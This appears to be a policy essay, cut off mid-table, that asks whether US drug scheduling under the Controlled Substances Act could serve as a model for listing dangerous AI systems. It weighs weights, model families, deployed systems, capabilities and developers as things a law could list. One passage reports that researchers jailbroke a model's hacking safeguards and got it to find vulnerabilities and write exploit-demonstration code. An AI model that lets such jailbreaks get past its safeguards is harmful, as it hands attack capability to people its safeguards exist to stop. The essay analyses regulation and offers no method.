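# Drug scheduling under the US Controlled Substances Act as a model for classifying dangerous AI systems

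## How the Controlled Substances Act lists a drug, and the argument for copying it

The Controlled Substances Act (CSA) is the US federal statute that restricts drugs with a risk of abuse and dependence. Congress passed it in 1970 to replace a patchwork of older drug laws dating back to the Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914. The CSA sorts restricted drugs into five lists, called schedules, each with its own controls and penalties. Congress wrote the first lists and let officials add to them, so a drug invented after 1970 could become illegal without a new vote in Congress. Scheduling is the official act of placing a drug on a schedule, moving it to another or taking it off.

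The power to add drugs matters because a law that bans heroin by name doesn't cover a compound that a chemist first makes next year. Legislators who worry about artificial intelligence have the same difficulty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a kind of AI that its sponsors hope will never exist. Their summary of the bill says the ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September 2026, while Forkast described it as an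 announcement that still lacked a bill number. If the bill became law, someone would have to decide which systems fit its definitions, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any that did. Officials have been making roughly similar decisions about drugs for more than fifty years.

### The five schedules and what follows from listing

A drug's schedule depends mainly on how likely people are to abuse it and whether it has an accepted medical use in the United States.

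| Schedule | What officials must find | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | High potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use, no accepted safety under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD |
| II | High potential for abuse, an accepted medical use, risk of severe dependence | Cocaine, fentanyl |
| III | Less potential for abuse than I and II, an accepted medical use, lower risk of dependence | Anabolic steroids |
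| IV | Low potential for abuse relative to III, an accepted medical use | Solriamfetol, a treatment for daytime sleepiness |
| V | Low potential for abuse relative to IV, an accepted medical use | Some cough medicines with codeine |

Nearly every duty and penalty in the statute depends on this classification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress. Once a drug is on a schedule, almost everyone who handles it except the patient must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the police agency in the Justice Department that runs the system. Manufacturers and distributors renew their registration every year. Registrants must take inventory every two years, record what they make, receive and sell, and report suspicious orders. For drugs in Schedules I and II, the DEA sets a national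 production quota each year and then a quota for each manufacturer. The aim is a closed system, in which only authorised people hold the drug between the factory and the patient.

Doctors cannot prescribe a Schedule I drug, and the only lawful work with it is federally approved research. Making, distributing or possessing any scheduled drug outside the closed system is a crime, and traffickers face large fines and long prison terms. A registered company that breaks the record-keeping rules usually commits no crime, although serious violations can lead to prosecution.

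The law professors David Pozen and Matthew Lawrence think the five lists offer less choice than they seem to. In an article for *Science*, republished as Cannabis Law Report's *The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist* (2026), they count three options. The government can ban medical and commercial access (Schedule I), allow medical use only (Schedules II to V), or leave the drug unscheduled and free of the CSA's controls. The statute has no option for ordinary adult use under special rules. Congress excluded alcohol and tobacco, the obvious candidates for such treatment, from the Act by name.

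### Listing by act of Congress

Congress can put a drug on a schedule by passing a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) traces eight statutes, including the original, that directly wrote or changed the schedules. Some made minor changes, such as two 1986 amendments to the entry for cocaine. Others added new drugs, such as the 1990 law that put anabolic steroids in Schedule III and the 2012 law that put a group of synthetic cannabinoids in Schedule I. In 2018 Congress removed hemp. The *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) has since added a class of fentanyl-related substances.

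Congress has also ordered the executive branch to list a drug. In 2000 it gave the Attorney General a deadline for scheduling the sedative GHB, and provided that GHB would count as scheduled if the deadline passed. An AI statute could use the same approach quite easily, since it leaves the detail to officials but prevents them from blocking a listing by doing nothing.

Legislation has advantages over an agency order. Congress can act immediately, needs no scientific findings, and faces narrower review in court. It can also create a new kind of control, whereas the DEA must fit every drug into one of the five existing schedules. Even so, the DEA has made most of the scheduling changes since 1970. Congress designed the Act to leave these decisions to agencies with the relevant expertise, and it has mostly let them decide.

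### Listing by agency order

The statute gives the scheduling power to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the DEA since 1973. The DEA can start the ordinary procedure on its own initiative, at the request of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), or in response to a petition from an interested party. DEA's *The Controlled Substances Act*, the agency's public guide to the law, lists interested parties ranging from drug manufacturers and medical societies to individual citizens. The DEA can turn a petition down if it finds the grounds insufficient, and a court will overturn the refusal only if it was arbitrary and capricious. According to Mikos (2024), in 1992, 2001, 2011 and 2016 the DEA refused petitions to move marijuana out of Schedule I.

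The DEA must ask HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation before proposing a rule. HHS gives the work to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which weighs eight statutory factors, including the drug's pharmacology and its history of abuse. The FDA then recommends whether to control the drug and on which schedule. The DEA must accept the scientific and medical findings. If the FDA recommends against control, the DEA may not schedule the drug. In other cases, the DEA maintains that the final decision is its own.

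After receiving the evaluation, the DEA reviews the evidence again and decides whether the drug meets the criteria for a particular schedule. If it does, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and offers interested parties a hearing. This process, called formal rulemaking, is more demanding than the one most federal agencies use. An administrative law judge presides over the hearing, much as in a trial, and the DEA must base its final rule on the evidence in the record.

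Anyone harmed by the final rule can then challenge it in a federal court of appeals. The court must accept the DEA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. For decades, courts also accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so the DEA can now expect less deference on the meaning of the CSA.

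The DEA can skip most of these steps with two kinds of order. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the DEA can give 30 days' notice and then issue a temporary scheduling order that puts the drug in Schedule I for two years. If an international drug treaty requires the United States to control a substance, the DEA can issue an order scheduling it without the usual findings or procedure.

The Congressional Research Service says the ordinary route takes "months or years," and published figures do not allow a much more precise estimate. In *Washington v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court cited an average of about nine years for petitions to reclassify drugs. That number came from the plaintiffs, who were challenging marijuana's place in Schedule I and cited the delay to argue that they should not have to petition the DEA first. Because the figure covers requests to change a drug's status,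 which the agency may be in no hurry to decide, it is a poor guide to how fast the DEA can list a new street drug that it wants to control.

Marijuana shows more clearly where delays occur. President Biden ordered a review in October 2022, and the Justice Department proposed a move to Schedule III in May 2024, a pace that the Congressional Research Service described as relatively quick. Then the process stalled. The administrative law judge cancelled the hearing planned for January 2025 and set no new date, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish the rule as fast as the law allows (Lawrence and Pozen, 2026, *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*). In May 2026 the proposal was still in the administrative process (Kreit, 2026, *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*). Marijuana is unusually contested, and a new synthetic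 opioid would presumably meet less opposition, but a commercially valuable AI system would probably meet at least as much as marijuana has.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer writes. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal limits on AI regulation, points out that weights are software, so people can copy and distribute them at will. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A derivative model is made from another model, either by training it further (fine-tuning) or by training a new model on its outputs (distillation).

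Regulators can identify a dangerous model in two main ways, by its training compute or by a capability evaluation. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in a special category of systemic risk, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). A capability evaluation tests whether a system can do a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network. Compute is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only loosely linked to danger. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI* (2025), calls it a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk. An evaluation measures danger more directly, but it needs a model to test, so the model that the law is meant to prevent may already exist by the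 time anyone has a result.

### The argument for transfer

The argument for copying the Controlled Substances Act has six premises. Listing an AI system here means officially placing it in a legally restricted or banned category.

1. **A legislature cannot list future AI systems by name.** Congress could not name unborn drugs in 1970, and AI is harder to foresee in one respect. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, warn that dangerous capabilities can arise in a model unexpectedly, so even its developer may not know in advance what it will be able to do.

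2. **An agency can recognise dangerous systems by criteria that the legislature states in advance.** The CSA has its eight factors and a set of required findings for each schedule. An AI statute would need something that officials can apply with similar confidence. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* shows how a drafter can fail here. Some proposed bans define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as whatever could lead to human extinction, and a regulator cannot use that definition before the harm occurs. The essay recommends crisp thresholds, on the pattern of nuclear treaties that ban concrete precursors of a weapon.

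3. **The agency can act before a dangerous system spreads.** A late listing still does some good with drugs, because each new dose has to come from somewhere and police can seize the supply. Once the weights of a model are on thousands of computers, there is no factory to close.

4. **The law can cover near-copies.** The CSA treats an unlisted drug as a Schedule I substance if it is substantially similar to a listed one and meant for human consumption. Without some counterpart for derivative models, a developer could escape a listing with a little further training.

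5. **Listing changes what people do.** The closed system works on companies that have a licence to lose, and criminal penalties are supposed to deter everyone else. For AI the premise is that developers, cloud providers and users would actually stop building, hosting or running a listed system, and would not simply move abroad or turn to an unlisted substitute.

6. **Officials can correct mistakes.** The CSA lets anyone petition to move or remove a drug, and a temporary order lapses by itself. In 1985 the DEA put two fentanyl relatives, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, under temporary control. The order expired in 1986, and the agency has since concluded that both are essentially inactive. An error in a permanent listing is much harder to undo, as the marijuana petitioners found.

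The argument depends on some of the six more than others. It is close to obvious that Congress cannot name future systems, and this is the reason to delegate at all. Speed is much more doubtful. Mark and Scher add up the time required for an ordinary federal rule, which follows a lighter procedure than the DEA's: up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment (180 for a complex rule), and up to 90 more days of review before publication. That comes to seven or eight months even with a short comment period, and the agency still has to draft the rule and answer the comments. If it needs to collect information from developers, a separate approval can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to exempt an AI agency from parts of this process. Congress made a similar fix to the CSA in 1984, when it added the temporary order fourteen years after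 writing the ordinary procedure.

A blunter objection is that the CSA has failed at its own job, which makes it a strange model to copy. Lawrence and Pozen hold that it fuelled mass incarceration, blocked access to useful drugs and enabled the opioid crisis. They trace the failure to three features of drugs. Bans backfire because demand barely falls when a drug becomes illegal. Manufacturers have strong reasons to manipulate both consumers and regulators. And scheduling decisions depend on conflicts of value that scientific expertise cannot settle. It is unclear whether demand for a banned AI system would be as hard to reduce as demand for an addictive drug. The other two features seem likely to apply to AI, since its developers are rich and even experts disagree about its risks.

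Yet Lawrence and Pozen would keep an administrative system that decides drug by drug, rather than return scheduling to Congress. Within that system, they would strip the DEA of its power to schedule, bring more people into the decisions and create new schedules for nonmedical use. Their reforms would preserve delegated listing, which is the part worth copying in an AI law.

### Has anyone proposed it?

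No one appears to have published a developed proposal to regulate AI on the model of drug scheduling. The closest is one sentence in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI. It recommends sorting AI systems into tiers of risk "akin to the five-tier U.S. classification of drugs", and cites the AI company Anthropic's internal safety levels as a second precedent.

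A system's tier, from 0 to 4, depends on how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Tier 0 systems face no requirements. For a Tier 3 system, which has all three properties, the developer needs government approval of its safety plan before training and a formal proof of controllability before release. Tier 4 systems, which exceed 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use, are banned pending international agreement.

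The Institute's proposal has five tiers, like the CSA's five schedules, but otherwise the two have little in common. The drug schedules weigh danger against medical value, while the Institute's tiers do not consider usefulness. More importantly, the proposal has no scheduling procedure. It does not describe petitions, scientific evaluation by a second agency or hearings, and it has no rule for near-copies. Aguirre's essay, which the Institute published, develops a similar scheme of tiered licences and does not mention drug schedules.

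Other writers also want AI law to anticipate future systems but don't use the Controlled Substances Act as their model. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany urges legislatures to pass restrictions now that would take effect automatically when AI reaches set milestones, up to absolute bans on some models. This would leave much less to an agency's later judgement. Mark and Scher use the FDA's approval of medicines, aircraft certification and nuclear reactor licensing as their examples, and they turn to the Atomic Energy Act for rules on secret research.

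The gap may exist because AI scholars looking for a precedent find a large literature on how the FDA approves medicines and very little on how the DEA schedules drugs. Lawyers have argued for decades over the right schedule for marijuana, but Lawrence and Pozen quote Kreit's earlier remark that "almost nothing has been written" about the classification system itself.

Approval and scheduling also start from opposite defaults. A new medicine stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so delay hurts the manufacturer. The CSA does not control a new substance until someone lists it or a prosecutor shows that it is a near-copy of a listed one, so delay helps the seller. An AI law modelled on the CSA would let developers train and release most models without asking permission. That might appeal to critics of current federal policy. A 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think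 tank, calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed and also objects that the AI industry has no clear public standard for which models the government considers too dangerous to release. A published list with stated criteria would provide one. The drawback is that the government has to find the dangerous system in time, and with drugs it can be slow to decide even after it has identified a possible danger. The DEA has named kratom, a tropical leaf with stimulant and sedative effects, a "drug of concern", but in January 2025 it was still on no federal schedule.

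## What exactly is listed: a molecule compared with an AI system

In December 2025 the DEA gave notice that it would put bromazolam, a street sedative from the same chemical family as Valium and Xanax, in Schedule I. In the notice, part of the Federal Register's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* series, the agency identified the drug by a chemical name that specifies how its atoms connect. It also covered the drug's "salts, isomers, and salts of isomers". A salt is the drug combined with an acid or a base, often to make it easier to dissolve or store. Isomers contain the same atoms in a different arrangement. Because the order covers these variants, a seller can't escape it by switching to one of them.

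A chemical structure suits a criminal law because it does not change. The bromazolam that police seize today is the same compound they first seized in 2016. Even when sellers press it into pills that look like prescription tablets, a chemist can identify it by comparing a sample with a reference standard, a pure specimen of known identity. By November 2025, a national database of forensic laboratory reports had recorded 15,241 encounters with the drug, from all 50 states. The DEA thinks the true number is higher, because laboratories need time to obtain reference standards for a new drug.

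Every sample of a molecule also acts in the same way in the body. Pharmacologists have found that bromazolam acts on the same type of brain receptor as approved sedatives, and this holds for any pill that contains it, whoever made the pill. Concentration complicates this for a few substances, such as 7-OH, which occurs in trace amounts in kratom leaf.

An AI model is much harder to define than a molecule. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, points out that models are not "immutable and easily separable entities" like physical products. Developers change models in small or large steps, and the study concludes that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. It cites the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still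 the same ship after its owners replace every part.

### One model with two legal statuses

The US government has already restricted AI models by name. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests, such as those for help with hacking, and divert them to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for Mythos 5 and released it only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

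Three days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. All its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls the directive the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

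Commerce identified its target by product name, as "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept its restrictions on Fable 5, according to a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was therefore the less restricted of the two until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both.

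Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes it as "a weaker version of Mythos", which is fair to a user's experience of it. The current versions are paired in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company can also rename a product or use the old name for something new, so an AI statute would have to define what each name on its list refers to.

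### Weights and model families

The narrowest thing a schedule could list is a particular set of weights. An inspector who has the file can compute its hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single number in the file changes it. In this respect, weights are easier to identify than a drug. They also fit existing law better than the alternatives. Rozenshtein considers them the cleanest target for export controls because they are the technology itself. Someone who sends questions to a hosted model never receives the weights, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the reply as a release of the model.

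A hash is too exact to use alone, though. People routinely round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it will run on a smaller computer. This changes most of the numbers in the file but often has little effect on what the model does. A workable order would need a clause covering rounded, compressed and reformatted copies, like the one covering a drug's salts and isomers, and the inspector would have to compare the weights directly. Fine-tuned copies are even harder to deal with. For hosted models, the inspector would also need access to the developer's servers to check the file.

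Listing a whole family of models would cover slightly modified versions, and EU law comes close to doing this. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), whatever the original developer builds from one large pre-training run, the first main stage of training, legally remains the same model. An outsider who modifies it becomes the provider of a new model only by using more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the outsider would have to use more than 10²⁵.

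An inspector would apply this rule by checking training records and could largely ignore the file. But the same modification can have different legal results depending on who makes it. A family listing would also cover harmless models in the family, such as a version cut down to translate contracts. And a developer could avoid the listing by starting again with a new pre-training run. That is expensive, but Caputo (2025) sees increasing evidence that progress through ever larger pre-training runs is ending. If so, a regulator will learn less about what a model can do from knowing which run it descends from.

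Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring how far a modified model's behaviour has moved from the original's. Testers can compare the two models' scores across a range of abilities, or their answers to individual questions. They can also estimate the change from the kind and amount of further training, which takes fewer resources. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers, and they doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

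### The system people actually use

Some of the danger lies outside the weights, as the two Claude products show. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses two further cases. OpenAI trained its o1 model, released in 2024, to reason before it answers, and such models reliably do better on many tasks when they get more computing time per question. The same weights might therefore fail a hacking test with one minute of computing time and pass it with an hour.

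The other case is a team of AI agents. A developer can divide a complex task among dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that the team is safer than one large model just because each member took less compute to train. They also imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data working with a much weaker model that has it. An inspector who tested each model separately could miss the risk.

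A regulator could respond by listing the deployed system, meaning the weights together with the tools, safeguards, number of copies and computing budget. The inspector would test the service as customers receive it and check the operator's settings. Drug law offers a rough precedent. Codeine on its own is in Schedule II, while some cough medicines containing small amounts of it are in Schedule V. In this analogy, Fable 5 is comparable to the cough medicine and Mythos 5 to codeine on its own.

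A manufacturer fixes the contents of a bottle when it seals the cap, but an operator can change an AI system after every inspection. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, warns that these systems change often and can move into a higher legal risk tier when someone puts them to a new use. If an order described the system in detail, an operator could escape it by changing one of those details, while a loose description would also cover other products built on the same model, including safe ones. A thief who obtained the weights could run them without the classifiers.

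### Listing a capability

Alternatively, the law could cover any system that can do a specified dangerous thing, whatever its name or origin. The June order shows the appeal of this approach. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), at least eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including the company's own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who set out the government's position, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. But if Anthropic's tests are right, Commerce restricted two products and left the same ability available in others.

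A capability listing would have treated all these models alike. Whether that is an advantage depends on where the capability threshold is set. A ban on models that can find simple vulnerabilities would cover much of the industry, including tools that defenders use every day.

To tell whether an AI system is listed, an inspector would have to run a capability evaluation, and the result would depend on the computing time, the tools and the number of copies used. The scheduling order would need to specify all of these, for example by covering any system that can break into a standard test network using less than $1,000 of computing. Developers could then keep a model just below that threshold or avoid testing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a perverse incentive not to investigate them.

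Even a harmless general ability is hard to define this way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of the tasks a general-purpose model must perform is not feasible. The Commission instead relies mainly on training compute and the type of output, but it still has to make exceptions. For example, a speech-transcription model can exceed the compute threshold tenfold and remain outside the category because it performs only one task.

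A capability corresponds to a drug's effects more than to its structure. Officials consider a drug's effects when they decide whether to schedule it, but the schedule lists the substance itself. If the law instead banned anything that calms people and can stop their breathing, a court might need a pharmacological study to decide whether a pill was illegal.

### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think these difficulties are a reason to stop using models as the trigger for regulation. In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they propose that the law cover large AI developers instead. Under their sample wording, a company would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. An inspector would start with the company's accounts and then look at how it trains, tests,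 secures and deploys its models.

They argue that drug law can focus on products because drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make the pill riskier. They compare AI companies instead to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. For this reason, US law regulates many financial firms largely as institutions.

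A rule about models also misses some risks that come from a developer's conduct rather than from the properties of a model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to screen an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check.

The rest of their case for a developer rule is mostly administrative. A regulator that relies on training compute has to decide whether to count failed runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data, and what to do about a model that keeps learning after release. It also has to decide how to treat a small model whose design came from research by a larger, regulated one. Under a developer rule, the company would report at regular intervals on dangerous new abilities in anything it was training, storing or running. It might also have to disclose any major decision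 likely to bring a large jump in capability. None of its legal duties would depend on whether it called the result a new model or an update. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its algorithms, and a high threshold would spare start-ups.

Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten US firms at the frontier.

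Their argument is persuasive about what happens inside those firms, but it doesn't cover people outside them, where drug law is strongest. The CSA applies to almost anyone who holds a listed drug without authorisation, whoever made it. A criminal who downloads a model may have spent nothing on AI research, and so would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. A developer rule could still require a safety review before release, and an August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues for one whether or not the company plans to publish the weights. But the rule could not recall copies after the weights were published. Restricting the leading firms would also gain little time, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones.

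Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. They write that a developer rule may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, although they would still want one for the leading firms. For the remaining risk, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". They mention strict controls on possessing and using powerful models, which is roughly the CSA's approach, but worry about the effect on personal liberty and doubt that such controls would work without close international coordination. They are more confident about hardening critical infrastructure against attack. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Ball has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, one of the firms that a developer rule would cover.

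### The closest match to a molecule

Of the five candidates, a particular set of weights is most like a molecule. It is fixed and the same in every copy, and an inspector with the file can identify it without relying on the developer's records. The law could also prohibit possessing it.

If the agency listed a model's weights, the listing wouldn't reflect how people run the model. The agency would have to judge the weights by the worst that someone could plausibly do with them, using good tools, many copies, no safeguards and a large computing budget. Since extra computing time can keep raising a model's score, officials would also have to choose a budget at which to stop testing. This approach seems right for an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it can leave the safeguards off. It may be too harsh for a hosted model, since it would have put Fable 5 in the same category as Mythos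 5, even though Fable's classifiers blocked the hacking tasks in Anthropic's own tests.

Following the codeine precedent, the agency could partly remedy this by placing the weights under strict controls and an approved hosted version under milder ones for as long as the operator maintains its safeguards. The agency would have to keep inspecting the operator, which would bring back some of the developer rule.

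The more serious problem with listing specific weights is that each rival model would need its own order. If Commerce had listed the weights behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Kimi K2.7 would still have been free to download, although by Anthropic's account it could find the same vulnerabilities.

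## The criteria for listing, and what would replace them for AI

Once an agency has settled what it can list, it needs criteria for deciding which AI systems to list. For drugs, section 811(c) of the Controlled Substances Act sets out eight factors that officials must consider, and section 812(b) sets out three findings that they must make before putting a drug on a particular schedule.

### Eight factors and three findings

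HHS and the DEA both work through the eight factors, which DEA (2024) listed in the notice proposing to move marijuana to Schedule III:

1. how likely people are to abuse the drug, on its own or compared with other drugs
2. what researchers have found about its effects on the body (its pharmacology)
3. how much scientists know about the drug in general
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now
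5. how widespread, lasting and serious that abuse is
6. what danger it poses to public health
7. how far users can become dependent on it, mentally or physically
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on a schedule

Three findings distinguish the five schedules: the drug's potential for abuse, whether it has an accepted medical use, and either its safety under medical supervision (for Schedule I) or the dependence it can cause (for Schedules II to V).

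Most of the factors supply evidence for one or two of the findings. The history and scope of abuse help show how high the potential for abuse is. Pharmacology and public health data bear on both abuse and safety, and the seventh factor is nearly the same as the dependence finding. The eighth factor is whether the substance is an immediate precursor, a chemical that manufacturers turn directly into a listed drug. Officials can list an immediate precursor without making the three findings.

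Accepted medical use has decided more cases than anything else because of how the DEA reads the Act, although none of the eight factors is about whether the drug is useful. The closest is the state of scientific knowledge. According to Kreit, the DEA puts every drug without an accepted medical use in Schedule I if its potential for abuse justifies any control at all. On this reading, a mildly risky drug with no accepted use belongs in the same schedule as heroin. The DEA also treats the safety finding as redundant, since a drug that nobody may use medically cannot have an accepted safe use. Mikos thinks the agency is wrong to make medical use decisive.

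### How officials measure potential for abuse

Congress defined none of these criteria. To set the minimum potential for abuse, officials and courts have relied on a 1965 drug law, under which isolated or occasional misuse is not enough. A 1966 rule gave four ways to meet that standard, and the DEA still uses them. Officials can show that people take the drug in hazardous amounts, that significant quantities leak out of legitimate channels, or that people take it on their own initiative without medical advice. The fourth way, and the only one that doesn't require a record of abuse, is to show that a new drug acts so much like a known drug of abuse that people will probably abuse it too.

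No comparable standard exists for deciding whether a drug's potential for abuse is high, moderate or low. In 1975 the lawyer who had drafted most of the DEA's regulations listed questions Congress had left open, such as whether organic harm is worse than psychological harm, and whether a truck driver's use of stimulants is less serious than a teenager's weekend use. Kreit finds that the DEA has never tried to answer them.

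The choice of measure can reverse which drug appears more harmful. When the DEA refused to reschedule marijuana in 2016, it relied on the large number of users and on raw counts of harm. Marijuana was involved in 455,668 emergency department visits in 2011, against 258,482 for heroin. In 2023 HHS divided visits by the number of users and found 1,529 visits per 100,000 marijuana users, slightly fewer than for alcohol, and 46,281 per 100,000 heroin users.

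An AI agency would face the same choice. If it counted incidents, the most popular chatbot would probably look the most dangerous. A rate per user would correct for popularity but would be a poor guide to a system that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone misused it. For that risk, officials need an estimate of the worst plausible harm, which neither drug measure provides.

### Two tests for accepted medical use

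The DEA at first took "currently accepted medical use" to mean FDA approval. In 1987 a federal appeals court rejected this in a case about MDMA (ecstasy), because a useful drug can lack approval for reasons unrelated to medicine. For example, companies may not apply for approval of a drug they can't patent. The DEA then wrote a list of eight requirements, and another court threw out three of them, including general use by doctors, because a Schedule I drug could apparently never meet them while the law restricted access to it.

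Since 1992 the agency has applied a five-part test to drugs without FDA approval. A drug must pass every part:

- Its chemistry must be known and reproducible.
- There must be adequate safety studies.
- There must be adequate and well-controlled studies proving that it works.
- Qualified experts must accept it.
- The scientific evidence must be widely available.

In practice the test requires randomised controlled trials of the kind that the FDA expects, and even one of those takes several years.

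In 2023 HHS adopted a more lenient alternative test. Officials first check whether licensed health professionals are supervising widespread medical use under state-authorised programmes. If so, they look for credible scientific evidence for at least one of those uses. For marijuana, HHS counted more than 30,000 authorised practitioners and six million patients. The FDA then reviewed seven conditions and found enough support for three: pain, nausea and vomiting, and loss of appetite caused by certain illnesses.

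Marijuana's schedule depends on which test applies. The plant can never pass the five-part test, however many trials researchers complete, because its chemistry varies from strain to strain. It does pass the HHS test, so the government could propose Schedule III. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2024 that the DEA's approach was "impermissibly narrow".

Kreit expects the courts to agree, now that they no longer defer to the agency's reading. Kreit also notes that the bill the Senate passed in January 1970 required a "well documented and approved" medical use for Schedule III, but Congress later replaced those words with "currently accepted". The FDA issued its rule requiring controlled trials only in May 1970, so the bill's drafters could not have been borrowing an established standard. This history is persuasive evidence against the five-part test, but weaker support for the HHS test.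 Mikos doubts that any drug except marijuana could pass the HHS test, because it depends so heavily on state programmes.

### Why a new drug starts in the strictest schedule

A new compound has no accepted medical use, because no doctor has prescribed it and nobody has run a trial. Officials must still find a potential for abuse before they can schedule it, but once they do, the DEA's reading leaves them only Schedule I. The listing makes it harder to do the research that might reveal a use. Scientists need FDA approval for the study and a special DEA registration, and they have more trouble recruiting volunteers.

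Few drugs have left Schedule I, and in most cases the change covered only a single patented product. In 1986 the DEA moved a synthetic form of THC, the main active ingredient in marijuana, to Schedule II after the FDA approved it. The change applied only to the drug dissolved in sesame oil inside a soft gelatin capsule, and THC itself stayed in Schedule I.

If an AI law used the same wording, any new model with a serious capacity for harm would qualify for the strictest category on the day its training ended. That might suit people who want a pause in AI development, but it would turn a system that restricts products only after they are listed into something close to a licensing system, without rules for granting a licence. Under a lenient test like that of HHS, a developer would also have a reason to release a model as widely as possible before the agency acted, because it could then cite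 its customers as evidence of accepted use.

Critics object more generally that the schedules mix a drug's danger with its usefulness. Lawrence and Pozen, in the article republished by Cannabis Law Report, add that the Act recognizes only medical usefulness. Officials cannot count a drug's religious, creative or social benefits, or the money and prison time that a milder rule would save. A drug's schedule is therefore an unreliable guide to its danger. Benzodiazepines, such as Valium, are in Schedule IV, but in the HHS comparison they put 73 of every 100,000 users in hospital, against 11 for marijuana.

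The schedules can reasonably consider a drug's usefulness along with its danger, because they settle who may have access to it, and a dangerous painkiller may be worth allowing for a patient dying of cancer. That patient receives the benefit and bears most of the risk. With a powerful AI system, the customer gets the benefit, but much of the risk falls on people who never use it. Usefulness is therefore a weaker reason to tolerate danger in AI than in medicine, at least when the danger is a catastrophe.

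### A table of AI counterparts

Six of the eight factors have a fairly natural AI counterpart, one has a rough counterpart and one has none.

| Factor for drugs | Closest AI counterpart | Can officials know it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Actual or relative potential for abuse | The worst harm that a user, or the system acting alone, could plausibly cause | Only as a forecast |
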